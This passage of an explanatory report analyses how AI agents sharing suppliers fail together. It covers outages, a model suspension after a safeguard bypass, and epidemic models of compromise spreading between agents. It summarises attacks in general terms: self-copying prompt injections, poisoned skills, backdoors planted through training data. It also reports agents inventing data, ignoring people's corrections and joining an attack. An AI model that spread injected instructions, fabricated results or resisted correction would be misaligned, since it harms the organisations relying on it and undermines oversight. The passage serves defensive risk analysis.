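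The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two copies of the same program conflicted, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The program updates the DNS entries for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS is the internet's directory of addresses, and programs use it to find DynamoDB. AWS ran three independent copies of the updating program so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

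One copy was running unusually late. Before starting, it had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but another copy then installed a much newer list, which the late copy overwrote with its old one. The other copy then ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB's main entry for the region with no addresses. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix the entry by hand.

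AWS restored the entry in about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts timed out before they could finish, and new attempts queued up. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, health checks wrongly took working equipment out of service because its network settings had not yet arrived. Servers that customers had already started kept running, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones until the following afternoon.

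The outage disrupted most services in AWS's most popular region (InfoQ, 2025), and more than 75 services at its height (Converge Digest). It also brought down the messaging service Signal for hours (heise online, *AWS Outage*). AWS does not give an estimate of its customers' losses.

The outage would have disrupted some agents even if their models were running elsewhere. The AWS service that issues temporary security tokens had errors for about an hour and a half after the outage began, and again the next morning. Some people also couldn't sign in to AWS in other parts of the world. In every region, customers of one AWS data product temporarily couldn't use a common type of login to run queries, because the product looked up user groups in Virginia. A firm in Frankfurt that kept its systems in Germany could therefore have lost access to its data because of a fault in an address list in Virginia.

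### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order can also cause many organisations to fail at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received a US export control directive at 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

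The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that the danger was slight because several older models could do the same. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the government did lift the 18-day-old controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Mythos 5 had gone back to selected US organisations after an approval on 26 June.

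*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written by lawyers for National Law Review, describes what it calls the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns companies to check internal tools and agents for forgotten connections to Fable 5. It singles out software that automatically adopts the newest model, which could have switched to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to switch.

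The damage was probably smaller than claimed. In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, the head of an Indian cyber security company said that firms had to return to older testing tools and manual code review, so fixes would take weeks instead of hours. But he said that banks were still designing their systems around the models, which had been out for only three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, so most firms could presumably go back to the model they had used the previous week, though a switch may need new testing and legal checks, according to National Law Review.

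The suspension is therefore strong evidence that a supplier can lose, within hours, the right to provide a model, but only weak evidence of how much harm losing an established model would do. A similar order against a model that firms had relied on for a year would probably hurt them far more. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders raised the alarm about the suspension.

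### How concentrated the suppliers are

Market share can understate how much depends on a supplier. CrowdStrike had 15 per cent of the market for security software in 2023, but its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, Axios reported. An AI model supplier with a modest share of all users could likewise supply most of the large banks, or most of the software companies that sell agents to everyone else. The OECD found that governments rely mainly on a few commercial products and freely downloadable models, which suggests this kind of concentration but does not measure it.

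Buying the same model through different clouds does little to reduce dependence on its maker. Customers could get Fable 5 through three of the largest cloud companies, and the order removed it from all three. In InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argues that using several clouds doesn't protect a business from a regulatory decision about the model's maker.

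Models from different companies can depend on the same cloud provider. AI Central points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, and also sells competing models. If a firm replaced an Anthropic model with one of Amazon's, it would have a new model supplier, but an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, might still disable both models. Counting the suppliers a firm has contracts with will therefore tend to overstate how many independent ones it has.

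An organisation that runs a free model on its own machines avoids some of these risks, because no supplier or government can switch off its copy. Free models may still share errors with other models, and Kurakin and colleagues found three leading free models much easier to hijack.

### Are large suppliers safer?

An organisation may still be safer with a large supplier than running its own systems. A small company may have nobody on duty at night, and its software may go unpatched for months. Large suppliers have specialists and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without its customers doing anything, and Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique on Fable 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. After the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries relying on physical computers took longer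 to recover, and described cloud-based systems as more resilient.

Greater reliability can outweigh the danger of failing together. Suppose the 1,000 organisations move from their own systems, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure, to one shared supplier with a 0.1 per cent chance. Expected failures drop from ten a year to one, although all 1,000 organisations now fail together about once in a thousand years. The move reduces the expected loss if each organisation loses less than ten times as much in a joint failure as it would failing alone. With *M*, *m* and *t* as in the earlier example, cutting *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the expected shortfall from 21 to 3.

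This defence works best for ordinary faults. For many firms, losing a supplier for a day probably doesn't cost ten times more when other firms lose it too. For some essential services it might. The defence also depends on the supplier being as reliable as it looks, which is hard to check for an event nobody expects to see in a working lifetime. AWS had built its update system with three copies to make it resilient, and the fault came from the way two of them interacted.

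Fast patching also carries a risk, because a faulty update can reach everyone by the same route as a good one. This happened to CrowdStrike's customers, whose service protected them by updating itself quickly. Anthropic's new filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. This is a mild nuisance for a person typing requests, but it could cause more trouble for an agent that changes models in the middle of a job. Releasing updates in stages would limit the effect of such mistakes, but would leave some customers exposed for longer when an update fixes a vulnerability that attackers already know about.

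Attackers pose a more serious problem because they choose their targets. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if an attacker's potential gain grows with the number of organisations using a model, while the effort needed to break it stays the same, each new customer makes an attack more worthwhile. The probability *p* then rises as the supplier gains customers, and adding agents makes matters worse instead of merely failing to help. Larger suppliers can also spend more on defence, which makes attacks harder, so the effect on *p* depends on whether the potential gain or the effort required grows faster. Even an excellent defender can only repair what it controls. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw for all its customers at once, but if an attacker had used it first, the patch would not have recovered the stolen emails.

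## How a failure spreads from one agent to others

Organisations can also fail together without sharing a supplier, because one agent's failure can cause failures in the agents that depend on it. Failures can spread through malicious instructions, stolen permissions, excess load, and false outputs that the next agent accepts as fact.

Suppose a supplier's agent tells a hospital's ordering agent that surgical gloves will arrive on Tuesday, when they will arrive on Friday. The ordering agent updates the stock forecast, and the hospital's scheduling agent books a full day of operations for Wednesday. Nobody has attacked the hospital, and both of its agents worked correctly with the information they had.

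A malicious instruction planted in text that an agent reads can spread to other agents if it includes a command to repeat it. Each agent that complies copies the instruction into its own messages and becomes a new source.

A failure can spread when an intruder who has compromised one agent uses another agent's permissions. The intruder might find a token for the ordering system in the delivery agent's files, or have the delivery agent ask the ordering agent to place an order. The Australian Signals Directorate and its allies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can affect the agent that trusts it and others beyond.

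A failure can spread through excess load, without anybody being deceived. An agent that gets no reply usually tries again, and if hundreds of agents do this at once, a slow service can stop responding altogether. The agents may then switch to another service and overload that too.

A better model might detect an odd delivery date or ignore a planted message, but it does little about a stolen access token or a flood of requests. Those require narrower permissions and traffic limits, respectively.

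### From a small flaw to a wider failure

One scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance involves all four. Some agents in the system plan the work, some look up information and others carry out the steps. They delegate tasks to each other and choose their own tools, with few checks. The guidance describes the events in general terms, so the insurer in this version is invented.

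1. An insurer's planning agent has a small flaw. Whenever a claim has no accident date, it draws up a new plan and hands the same vague task to the other agents. Each round produces more messages and more tool calls.
2. After a few hundred such claims, the system runs short of capacity and document searches begin to fail.
3. An agent that can't find a repair estimate makes up a plausible one. The agents further along accept it as real.
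4. The usual valuation tool isn't responding, so an agent picks an unfamiliar one from another company. The tool is malicious, and its reply contains instructions.
5. The agent follows the instructions and passes them to a second agent, which trusts messages from its peers. False information spreads further, and the attacker gets access to confidential customer files.

By the end, the insurer has a slow service, wrong estimates and a data leak. Fixing the original flaw would resolve only the slow service.

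This outcome requires five things to go wrong in turn. If each had an even chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time. The steps are not independent, though, because a system under strain is more likely to produce false outputs and to fall back on unfamiliar tools. The least likely step is probably the choice of a malicious tool, since overload doesn't make the catalogue more likely to contain one. Without a malicious tool, the insurer would have delays and some wrong estimates but no leak.

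The early steps are also the easiest to interrupt. A limit on how often the planning agent can replan the same claim would have ended the episode before any agent made up an estimate. The failure spreads to other organisations only if the insurer's agents pass false estimates or planted instructions to outside agents, such as a garage's.

### The threshold for a large outbreak

Nagaraj and Lee use an epidemic model to work out how far a compromise could spread. Two agents are linked if one can pass the compromise to the other, for example through a shared credential or code repository. Each agent has *c* links on average, and the compromise passes along each link with probability *q*. The branching ratio, *b* = *cq*, is roughly how many more agents each compromised agent compromises early on.

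If *b* is less than 1, each round of infections is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak dies out. With *c* = 4 and *q* = 0.2, *b* is 0.8, and a single compromised agent leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 compromised agents, including itself. This average is the same whether the network has a thousand agents or a million.

If *b* is more than 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs out of new agents to reach. A large outbreak then affects a fraction *S* of all agents, where

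*S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*)

The equation comes from the probability that an agent escapes the failure. In a large network, an agent has an average of *bS* transmitting links to affected agents. It escapes only if it has none, which has probability e^(−*bS*). This must equal the fraction of agents that escape, 1 − *S*. If *b* = 2, for example, *S* is about 0.8, because e^(−1.6) is about 0.2.

The table keeps *c* at 4 and varies the chance that a link transmits.

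| Chance that a link transmits (*q*) | Branching ratio (*b*) | Share of agents in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | No large outbreak |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |

A small change near the threshold can therefore make outbreaks much larger. If an organisation's agents went from four links each to six, with *q* still at 0.2, outbreaks that had affected about five agents could reach nearly a third of all its agents. Staff might foresee this only if they had counted the links, because every earlier incident would have been small.

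Even above the threshold, some outbreaks die out by chance. The probability that an outbreak starting from a random agent becomes large is also *S*, so with *b* = 2 about one in five stays small.

Dividing the network into sealed segments limits the damage. With ten equal segments and *b* = 2, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach 80 per cent of one segment, or about 8 per cent of all agents. This assumes that agents still average four links each, all inside their own segment. If an organisation instead divided a random network by cutting every link between segments and adding none, the network would lose nine-tenths of its links, *b* would fall to 0.2, and there would be no large outbreaks. Organisations would presumably keep agents that work together in the same segment, so the 8 per cent figure is probably the better estimate.

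The cap also applies only to outbreaks with one starting point. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment can still reach the full 80 per cent. Some outbreaks die out, so the attacker may need more than one attempt in some segments, but AI makes it easy to try again. Segmentation is therefore more reliable against accidents, which usually start in one place, than against determined attackers.

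### Hubs and shared weaknesses

The model assumes a random network, in which any two agents are equally likely to have a link. Real networks tend to have hubs, such as an agent that assigns work to hundreds of others or a file store that every agent reads. An outbreak finds hubs quickly because so many links lead to them, and once it reaches one it has many ways out. For a network with hubs that is otherwise random, the branching ratio becomes

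*b* = *q* × (average of *k*(*k* − 1)) ÷ (average of *k*)

where *k* is the number of links an agent has. This is a standard result from the epidemic research on which Nagaraj and Lee draw.

Suppose that 1 per cent of agents have 103 links and the rest have three, so the average is still four. With *q* = 0.2, *b* is about 5.6 instead of 0.8. The random network had no large outbreaks at this *q*, but large outbreaks in this one reach about 21 per cent of agents. An accident at a random agent causes a large outbreak about a fifth of the time, whereas an attacker who starts at an agent with 103 links almost always causes one.

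An outbreak can be smaller in a network with hubs. At *q* = 0.5, it reaches about 71 per cent of agents in this network, compared with 80 per cent in the random one, because most agents here have only three links through which it could reach them. Defenders can also benefit from concentrating on the hubs. If the busiest 1 per cent of agents could not pass anything on, *b* would stay below 1 even at *q* = 0.5.

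Another assumption is that links transmit independently. This is doubtful when the agents run on the same model, because text that hijacks one of them will probably hijack others. Suppose that *q* averages 0.2 because one attack in five works on every agent and the rest work on none. The average branching ratio is still 0.8, which suggests that the network is safe. But for the attacks that work, *q* is 1 and *b* is 4, and the outbreak reaches about 98 per cent of agents. An organisation that estimated *q* by averaging over many test attacks could miss this risk.

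The model fits the spread of malicious instructions and stolen permissions better than the spread of excess load. An agent may cope with extra requests from two neighbours and then stop working when a third adds more, in which case no single link transmitted the failure. Excess load can therefore build up for some time with no visible effect and then bring down many agents at once.

### Persuasion and deference

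A compromised agent can ask another agent to do something harmful even if shared credentials and repositories are secure. The second agent may comply because the request looks like part of its job. Nagaraj and Lee treat these requests as a second network on top of the technical one. If each agent can send messages to *c′* others on average, and each recipient accepts a harmful request with probability *p*, the combined branching ratio is *cq* + *c′p*.

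For example, an organisation might calculate that its technical links give a ratio of 0.8 and conclude that it is safe. If requests between agents add another 0.4, the true ratio is 1.2 and a large outbreak would reach 31 per cent of its agents. Dividing up the technical network gives much less protection if agents can still message each other freely across the boundaries.

The two ratios can be added only if a persuaded agent can then spread the harm in both ways. This is plausible if the harmful action is to save a file that other agents open. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, an outbreak becomes large only when one of the ratios exceeds 1 alone, so ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 would not produce a large outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

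Agents can also fail together with no compromise at all, by copying each other. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of deference, the harm an agent does has a part of its own, which averages *x*, and a part equal to λ times the average harm that the others are doing. The number λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far agents follow their peers. If the average harm is *L*, then *L* = *x* + λ*L*, so

*L* = *x* ÷ (1 − λ)

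When λ is 0.5, deference doubles the average harm. Independent errors still average out over a large number of agents, so the total is just as steady from year to year, and deference alone does not create unusually bad years.

This changes if agents defer more when conditions are bad. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, converted into pounds, each agent's own errors cost £150 a day on average. On most days λ is 0.1 and the total cost per agent is £167. On the 3 per cent of days when agents are under stress, λ rises to 0.6 and the cost rises to £375. The worst 5 per cent of days therefore cost an average of £292 per agent, compared with £173 across all days. Neither adding agents nor giving each one a different model reduces this gap.

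Nagaraj and Lee present this as common risk among agents that share no model, prompt or tool, but the agents do share the same periods of stress. Splitting them into 16 groups that come under stress independently cuts the gap between the worst days and the average from £119 to £23. In a market-wide crisis, when the split would matter most, all 16 groups would be under stress on the same day, so it would achieve little.

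It is not known whether agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. The closest evidence they cite is from Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a trading experiment that other researchers had run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They copied the crowd against their own information in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals.

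That is reassuring for agents with ordinary instructions. When told to maximise profit, however, the models began to follow the crowd when this was profitable, and sometimes when it wasn't. How much an agent defers to others therefore depends partly on its operator's instructions. The experiment did not put the models under stress, but it could be adapted to do so, for instance by giving them less time or conflicting information.

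Experiments in which agents discuss a question have had more worrying results. In research cited by Reid and colleagues, adding one persuasive, dishonest agent to a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30 per cent of the group towards a false answer. The difference may arise because traders in the herding experiment see only what others bought and sold, whereas agents in a debate also read each other's arguments.

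### Experiments on spreading instructions

The most recent experiments suggest that an attacker can reach many agents through the tools they share, without one agent infecting the next. Qu and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the documentation for "skills", add-ons that agents download from marketplaces. According to Reid and colleagues, the instructions regularly got past the models' safety training and the surrounding defences in four major agent frameworks, and public vulnerability records already include confirmed cases. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that malicious tool descriptions on live servers were also highly effective.

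An attacker can also target an earlier stage of the supply chain, when the model is trained. Boisvert and colleagues altered a small fraction of the example tasks used to train an agent's model. This gave the model a hidden weakness that survived later training, and attackers could use it to extract confidential information more than 80 per cent of the time. Any agent built on that model would inherit the weakness. In all these experiments, the failure spreads through a tool or model that agents share.

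In 2024, two papers described instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a self-copying prompt that spread between AI email assistants in tests, and named it after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Lee and Tiwari described "prompt infection", in which instructions make each agent pass the attack to the agents it communicates with. These experiments showed that the mechanism works, but on models that are now two years old.

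An instruction that copies itself word for word is a fixed attack, which current models mostly resist. If *q* were 2.9 per cent, the highest success rate for fixed attacks among the *BrowseSafe++* results given earlier, an agent would need about 35 links to bring *b* up to 1. The real number is probably higher, because a hijacked agent must also pass the text on in a form that the next agent reads.

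Attacks tailored to the target succeeded at least 30 per cent of the time in those results, and at that rate four links would be enough. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether an attack can adapt as it spreads. Madkour-Nada and colleagues warn of a "morphing" infection, in which each compromised agent rewrites the instructions before sending them on. However, tailoring an attack could take dozens of attempts, and defenders would have a good chance of noticing that many strange messages from one colleague's agent to another's.

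A low attack success rate gives little protection when many agents read the same public page or message board. If 1,000 agents read a post and it hijacks 0.5 per cent of them, the attacker gains five agents, each of which can publish more malicious posts.

Reid and colleagues list several defences against such infections. Organisations can filter out text that looks like an instruction, limit agents to monitored channels, and label data with its origin so that investigators can trace an infection to its source. They can also have a separate model rephrase each message before it reaches the next agent. This should disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording, but it may not help if the new wording keeps the harmful request. In one of the report's examples, an agent summarises a malicious reply and passes on its instructions in the summary.

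It is safer to give the rephrasing to an agent that has no permission to act. If an instruction hijacks that agent, it can't send payments or change files. It might still pass on a misleading summary, so the next agent should treat the summary as information to check, not as an order.

### Experiments on spreading errors

Ordinary errors spread too, and agents are poor at catching each other's mistakes. Barrak tested a system in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. Reid and colleagues report that a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. The critic gave much less protection than it appeared to.

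Many failures occur at the handover between agents. A study cited by Reid and colleagues found that poor coordination accounted for about a third of failures in systems with several agents. Some agents withheld information that others needed, and some guessed when they should have asked.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request as a sentence that leaves out where the contractor lives and which class to book. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form with a box for the departure airport, the booking agent would have seen that the box was empty and asked.

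Forms work well within one company but less well between companies, which may use the same word differently. If a seller takes a field labelled "deadline" to mean the day goods leave the warehouse, and the buyer takes it to mean the day they arrive, both companies' agents would still record a successful exchange.

Adding agents to check an answer helps only if their judgements are reasonably independent. Reid and colleagues suggest having agents answer before they see the others' answers, assigning one of them to disagree, and using different models. They also recommend comparing the final result with the user's original request, because every agent can do its part correctly and the result can still be something the user did not ask for.

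### The Australian report's failure modes

Reid and colleagues organise their report on multi-agent systems by who has authority over the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several organisations may operate under agreed rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment where nobody is in charge. The kinds of failure that occur in the more controlled settings can also occur in the less controlled ones.

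| Who governs the agents | Main failures between agents | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Misunderstood handovers; errors that pass down a chain; agreement on a wrong answer; gradual drift away from the facts; private data that reaches the wrong person | The organisation |
| Several organisations with agreed rules | Malicious instructions that cross company boundaries; deceptive bargaining; overuse of a shared resource; price collusion; agents lured onto outside channels; markets that swing because many agents react alike | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system |
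| No common authority | Infection through public tools; one attacker posing as many agents; agents that distort the registries and ratings others rely on; groups with abilities that no single agent has | Mostly joint efforts, since no organisation controls the environment |

The report also describes how supervision can fail. Agents can make more decisions than people can review, and tests of individual agents may miss problems that appear only when they interact. If an organisation shuts down an agent that has started others, the others may keep running. When a failure involves agents from different companies, each company has only its own logs, so it may be impossible for anyone to reconstruct what happened.

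In another example from the report, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During a negotiation lasting several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. This would be easy to fix inside one company, but here the seller has a deal and may have started shipping, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The loss is modest for one company, but the same fault in a popular purchasing agent could commit many firms to purchases they had tried to prevent.

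Agents that each behave sensibly can together overload a shared resource. In the GovSim experiments by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, they quickly used it up in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available. A computing budget or a public service's booking system could be exhausted in the same way if every user's agent takes as much as it can. An organisation achieves little by restraining its own agents when others do not, so whoever runs the resource has to set the limit.

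Markets can produce repeated surges in demand. Suppose thousands of households use agents to find the cheapest energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it within minutes. It can't serve so many customers, so it raises its price, and the agents move to the next cheapest supplier, which then has the same problem. This can happen without the agents exchanging messages or making an error. A compulsory delay between choosing a supplier and switching would slow the cycle.

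Reid and colleagues base some of these failures on experiments and some on public cases, but others, such as agents taking over the infrastructure they use, are mostly theoretical. Their report is more useful for identifying who could stop each failure than for estimating how often it happens.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found that interactions between agents create additional risks. But evidence from deployed systems remains limited, partly because few organisations have connected their agents. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups around mid-2026 and found that agents rarely coordinated by design. The main exception was programming, where one agent often starts several others to work on parts of a task.

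Many customer-facing systems also have features that help keep failures from spreading. One agent hands the whole case to another and then stops, so only one is active at a time and little information is lost between them. When an agent deals with another company, the other side is often still a person. Walmart's agents, for example, negotiate with human representatives of its suppliers.

The average number of links between different organisations' agents is probably low now, so an outbreak across many companies would be hard to start. The number could rise without anybody planning it. A company may design a service for human customers and find that some of them have started sending agents instead. Agents can also affect each other through a shared calendar, document or code repository, even if their owners never connected them. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in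 62 per cent of tools on one common type of server in early 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier. A fault in one coding agent could therefore reach other agents through the tools it writes.

The clearest field example of a falsehood spreading between agents comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet model to look it up. The Claude agent found nothing and created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list despite repeated corrections from people, and each wasted more than eight hours before somebody stopped them.

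The error spread among the agents in the AI Village even though they ran on models from different companies. It persisted because the file containing it remained after the conversation had moved to other things. The experiment had few of the controls a business would use, so it shows that such an error can persist but not that this is common.

Malicious instructions are already common on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts to inject instructions in 72 hours. Sixty of them were copies of a single post. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on. A separate disclosure revealed that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could have changed a post after an agent's owner had checked it and found it harmless.

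More than half of the agents that used the message board behind the Hugging Face breach joined the attack, which is stronger evidence that harmful behaviour can spread between capable agents. But these agents lacked their usual safeguards and had similar goals, which made cooperation easier than it would be among agents from unrelated firms.

Public records would probably miss many smaller cases. Reid and colleagues note that incident databases record harm only once it becomes public, and companies have reason to keep embarrassing failures private. An error that passed through three of a bank's agents before an employee corrected it would leave no public trace. A failure that stopped work at hundreds of organisations would be much harder to hide, so the absence of a known case is reasonable evidence that nothing on that scale has happened. It is weaker evidence that nothing on that scale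 will happen, because agents in different organisations have so far had few ways to affect each other.

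## What a large failure could do to finance and public services

The harm from a large failure depends more on what people need from the affected computers at the time, and whether they can get it some other way, than on how many computers stop. If every cinema's booking system failed for two days, it would annoy customers and cost the cinemas money, but people could die if the systems that hospitals use to match blood to patients failed for that long.

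### From outage to public harm

Some services have deadlines. Dialysis patients can't wait an extra week for treatment, and banks have to make certain payments before the settlement system closes for the day. An outage may do little harm if it ends before the deadline but a great deal if it lasts an hour longer.

Some services have few or no substitutes. A country usually has one benefits agency and very few ways of moving large sums between banks. *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, describes how losing a major payments network would disrupt industries and supply chains that had not themselves been attacked.

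Organisations can also return to manual, paper-based work, as long as they still have people who know how to do it. Using agents tends to leave fewer such people, because saving staff time is a common reason for adopting them. The same failure could therefore do more damage five years after an agent's introduction than in its first month, when the staff it replaced were still there. Danielsson (2025) makes a related point about markets in *AI and financial stability*: an exchange can suspend trading, but a firm can't simply switch off AI that its other systems need, and doing so might cause more disruption than the fault.

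Loss of trust can prolong the harm after the fault is fixed. People who have received a false tax demand may ignore a later one that is correct. The effect is faster in finance, because a firm that doubts another firm's records has good reason to withdraw its money before anyone knows whether the records are wrong.

### Payments that do not arrive

Banks and other financial firms expect to fund much of what they pay out each day from incoming payments. Suppose an AI agent that releases one firm's payments stops working, or an attacker hijacks it to withhold them. The firm owes £100 million to a second firm, which owes £100 million to a third, and so on down a chain. Every firm after the first has £30 million in spare cash.

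The second firm pays the £30 million it has and is £70 million short. The third pays the £30 million it receives plus £30 million of its own, and is £40 million short. The fourth is £10 million short, and the fifth pays in full. One missing payment has caused shortages totalling £120 million, but they shrink along the chain and then stop.

Now suppose the firms don't know where the problem is, and their own payment agents hold on to spare cash until they find out, which is a defensible choice for each agent to make for its owner. The second firm pays nothing, so the third receives nothing and pays nothing either. Four payments of £100 million fail, and there is no reason for the failures to stop at the fifth firm.

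A central bank can clear this kind of jam by lending the missing cash, as long as it can tell who owes what to whom. A false record is therefore more dangerous than a delay. Nagaraj and Lee consider a firm that settles a large share of payments between banks (called a settlement agent, though it is not an AI), where the banks use AI agents to manage cash and send payments through it. The bad outcomes they describe are a halt during settlement hours, a batch of irreversible payments to the wrong accounts, and a corrupted ledger.

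They also argue that closer monitoring of payments could push a capable attacker towards the ledger, where activity is harder to detect. In their illustrative calculation, the share of the attacker's effort that goes into the ledger rises from 14 per cent to almost 100 per cent as spending on detection grows. This assumes that the attacker has a fixed amount of effort and will use all of it on one route or the other. Many thieves would presumably give up once the easier route closed.

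How far the damage would spread depends on which firms the failure hits. Nagaraj and Lee cite a study of the US wholesale payment system by Eisenbach and colleagues (2022), which found that an attack on the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value. They also cite Duffie and Younger (2019), who describe a "cyber run", in which an attack causes a loss of confidence that spreads between institutions, as in a bank run. Both works analyse hypothetical attacks, and neither depends on AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee add agents to the analysis using equations with invented parameters.

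### Selling at the same moment

Markets provide more observed evidence, though again not from AI agents. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes how some hedge funds sold out of similar positions in UK government bonds in the weeks after war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. The funds' net borrowing against these bonds fell by £19 billion, or 21 per cent. The interest rate on two-year UK government debt rose by a full percentage point, partly because of this selling, but the market kept working.

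When funds invest with borrowed money, selling by one can force others to sell. Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of bonds, bought with £100 million of their own money and £900 million of loans. If bond prices fall by 1 per cent, each fund loses £10 million, a tenth of its own money. To get back to holding ten pounds of bonds for every pound of its own money, each fund has to sell about £90 million of bonds, or £900 million across all ten. If those sales push the price down by another 0.5 per cent, the funds have to sell again, with each round of sales about half the size of the last. In all, the price falls by roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2 per cent.

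The result depends heavily on who is available to buy. Over a week, pension funds and insurers can find the cash to buy cheap bonds. If nothing changes except the funds' speed, and all ten sell within ten minutes, only traders already watching the market can respond. The same sales might then push the price down by 0.8 per cent instead of 0.5, and the total fall would be about 5 per cent.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that with AI, a financial crisis that once took days to unfold could take minutes or hours. The paper models investors who must guess what others will do. Each has more reason to sell if others are selling, and whoever sells first gets the best price. AI helps investors process information and react quickly, but it also gives them similar data and leads them to similar conclusions. The AIs steady the market if they judge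 a shock to be mild, but they all sell at once if they conclude that others will sell. As a result, markets in the model are calmer on ordinary days, but crises are worse.

This result is theoretical. For an observed case, Danielsson and Uthemann cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. The trading programs involved were conventional ones, not agents built on language models. The crash is good evidence that automated trading can move faster than people can intervene, but the quick recovery suggests that speed doesn't always make the damage last.

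It is also unclear whether agents would follow each other. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, language models copied the crowd less often than finance professionals did, until the researchers told them to maximise profit. Nagaraj and Lee are more worried about attackers. False data in a shared market feed, or an injected instruction that works on every agent running the same model, could make many agents sell together. An attacker could wait for a week when markets were already under strain and staff had the least time to check.

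In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, concluded that firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. It expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. In April, the Bank told MPs that it was running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

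By June Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, was suggesting new rules for AI agents. Seers reports in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that she thinks firms probably can't have a person approve everything an agent does. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports her warning that AI could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. But her most immediate concern was cyber attacks, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*, which also reports her call for supervisors to stress-test disruption at several firms at once. Breeden explains in *Modernising money and markets* that the Bank is still developing ways to simulate how trading agents might interact. Its concern about agents herding therefore rests on reasoning and models rather than on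 observed herding by AI agents in a market.

### A benefits agency gets it wrong

A failure in government would probably look quite different, with no crash and no obvious first day. The agency in this example is invented.

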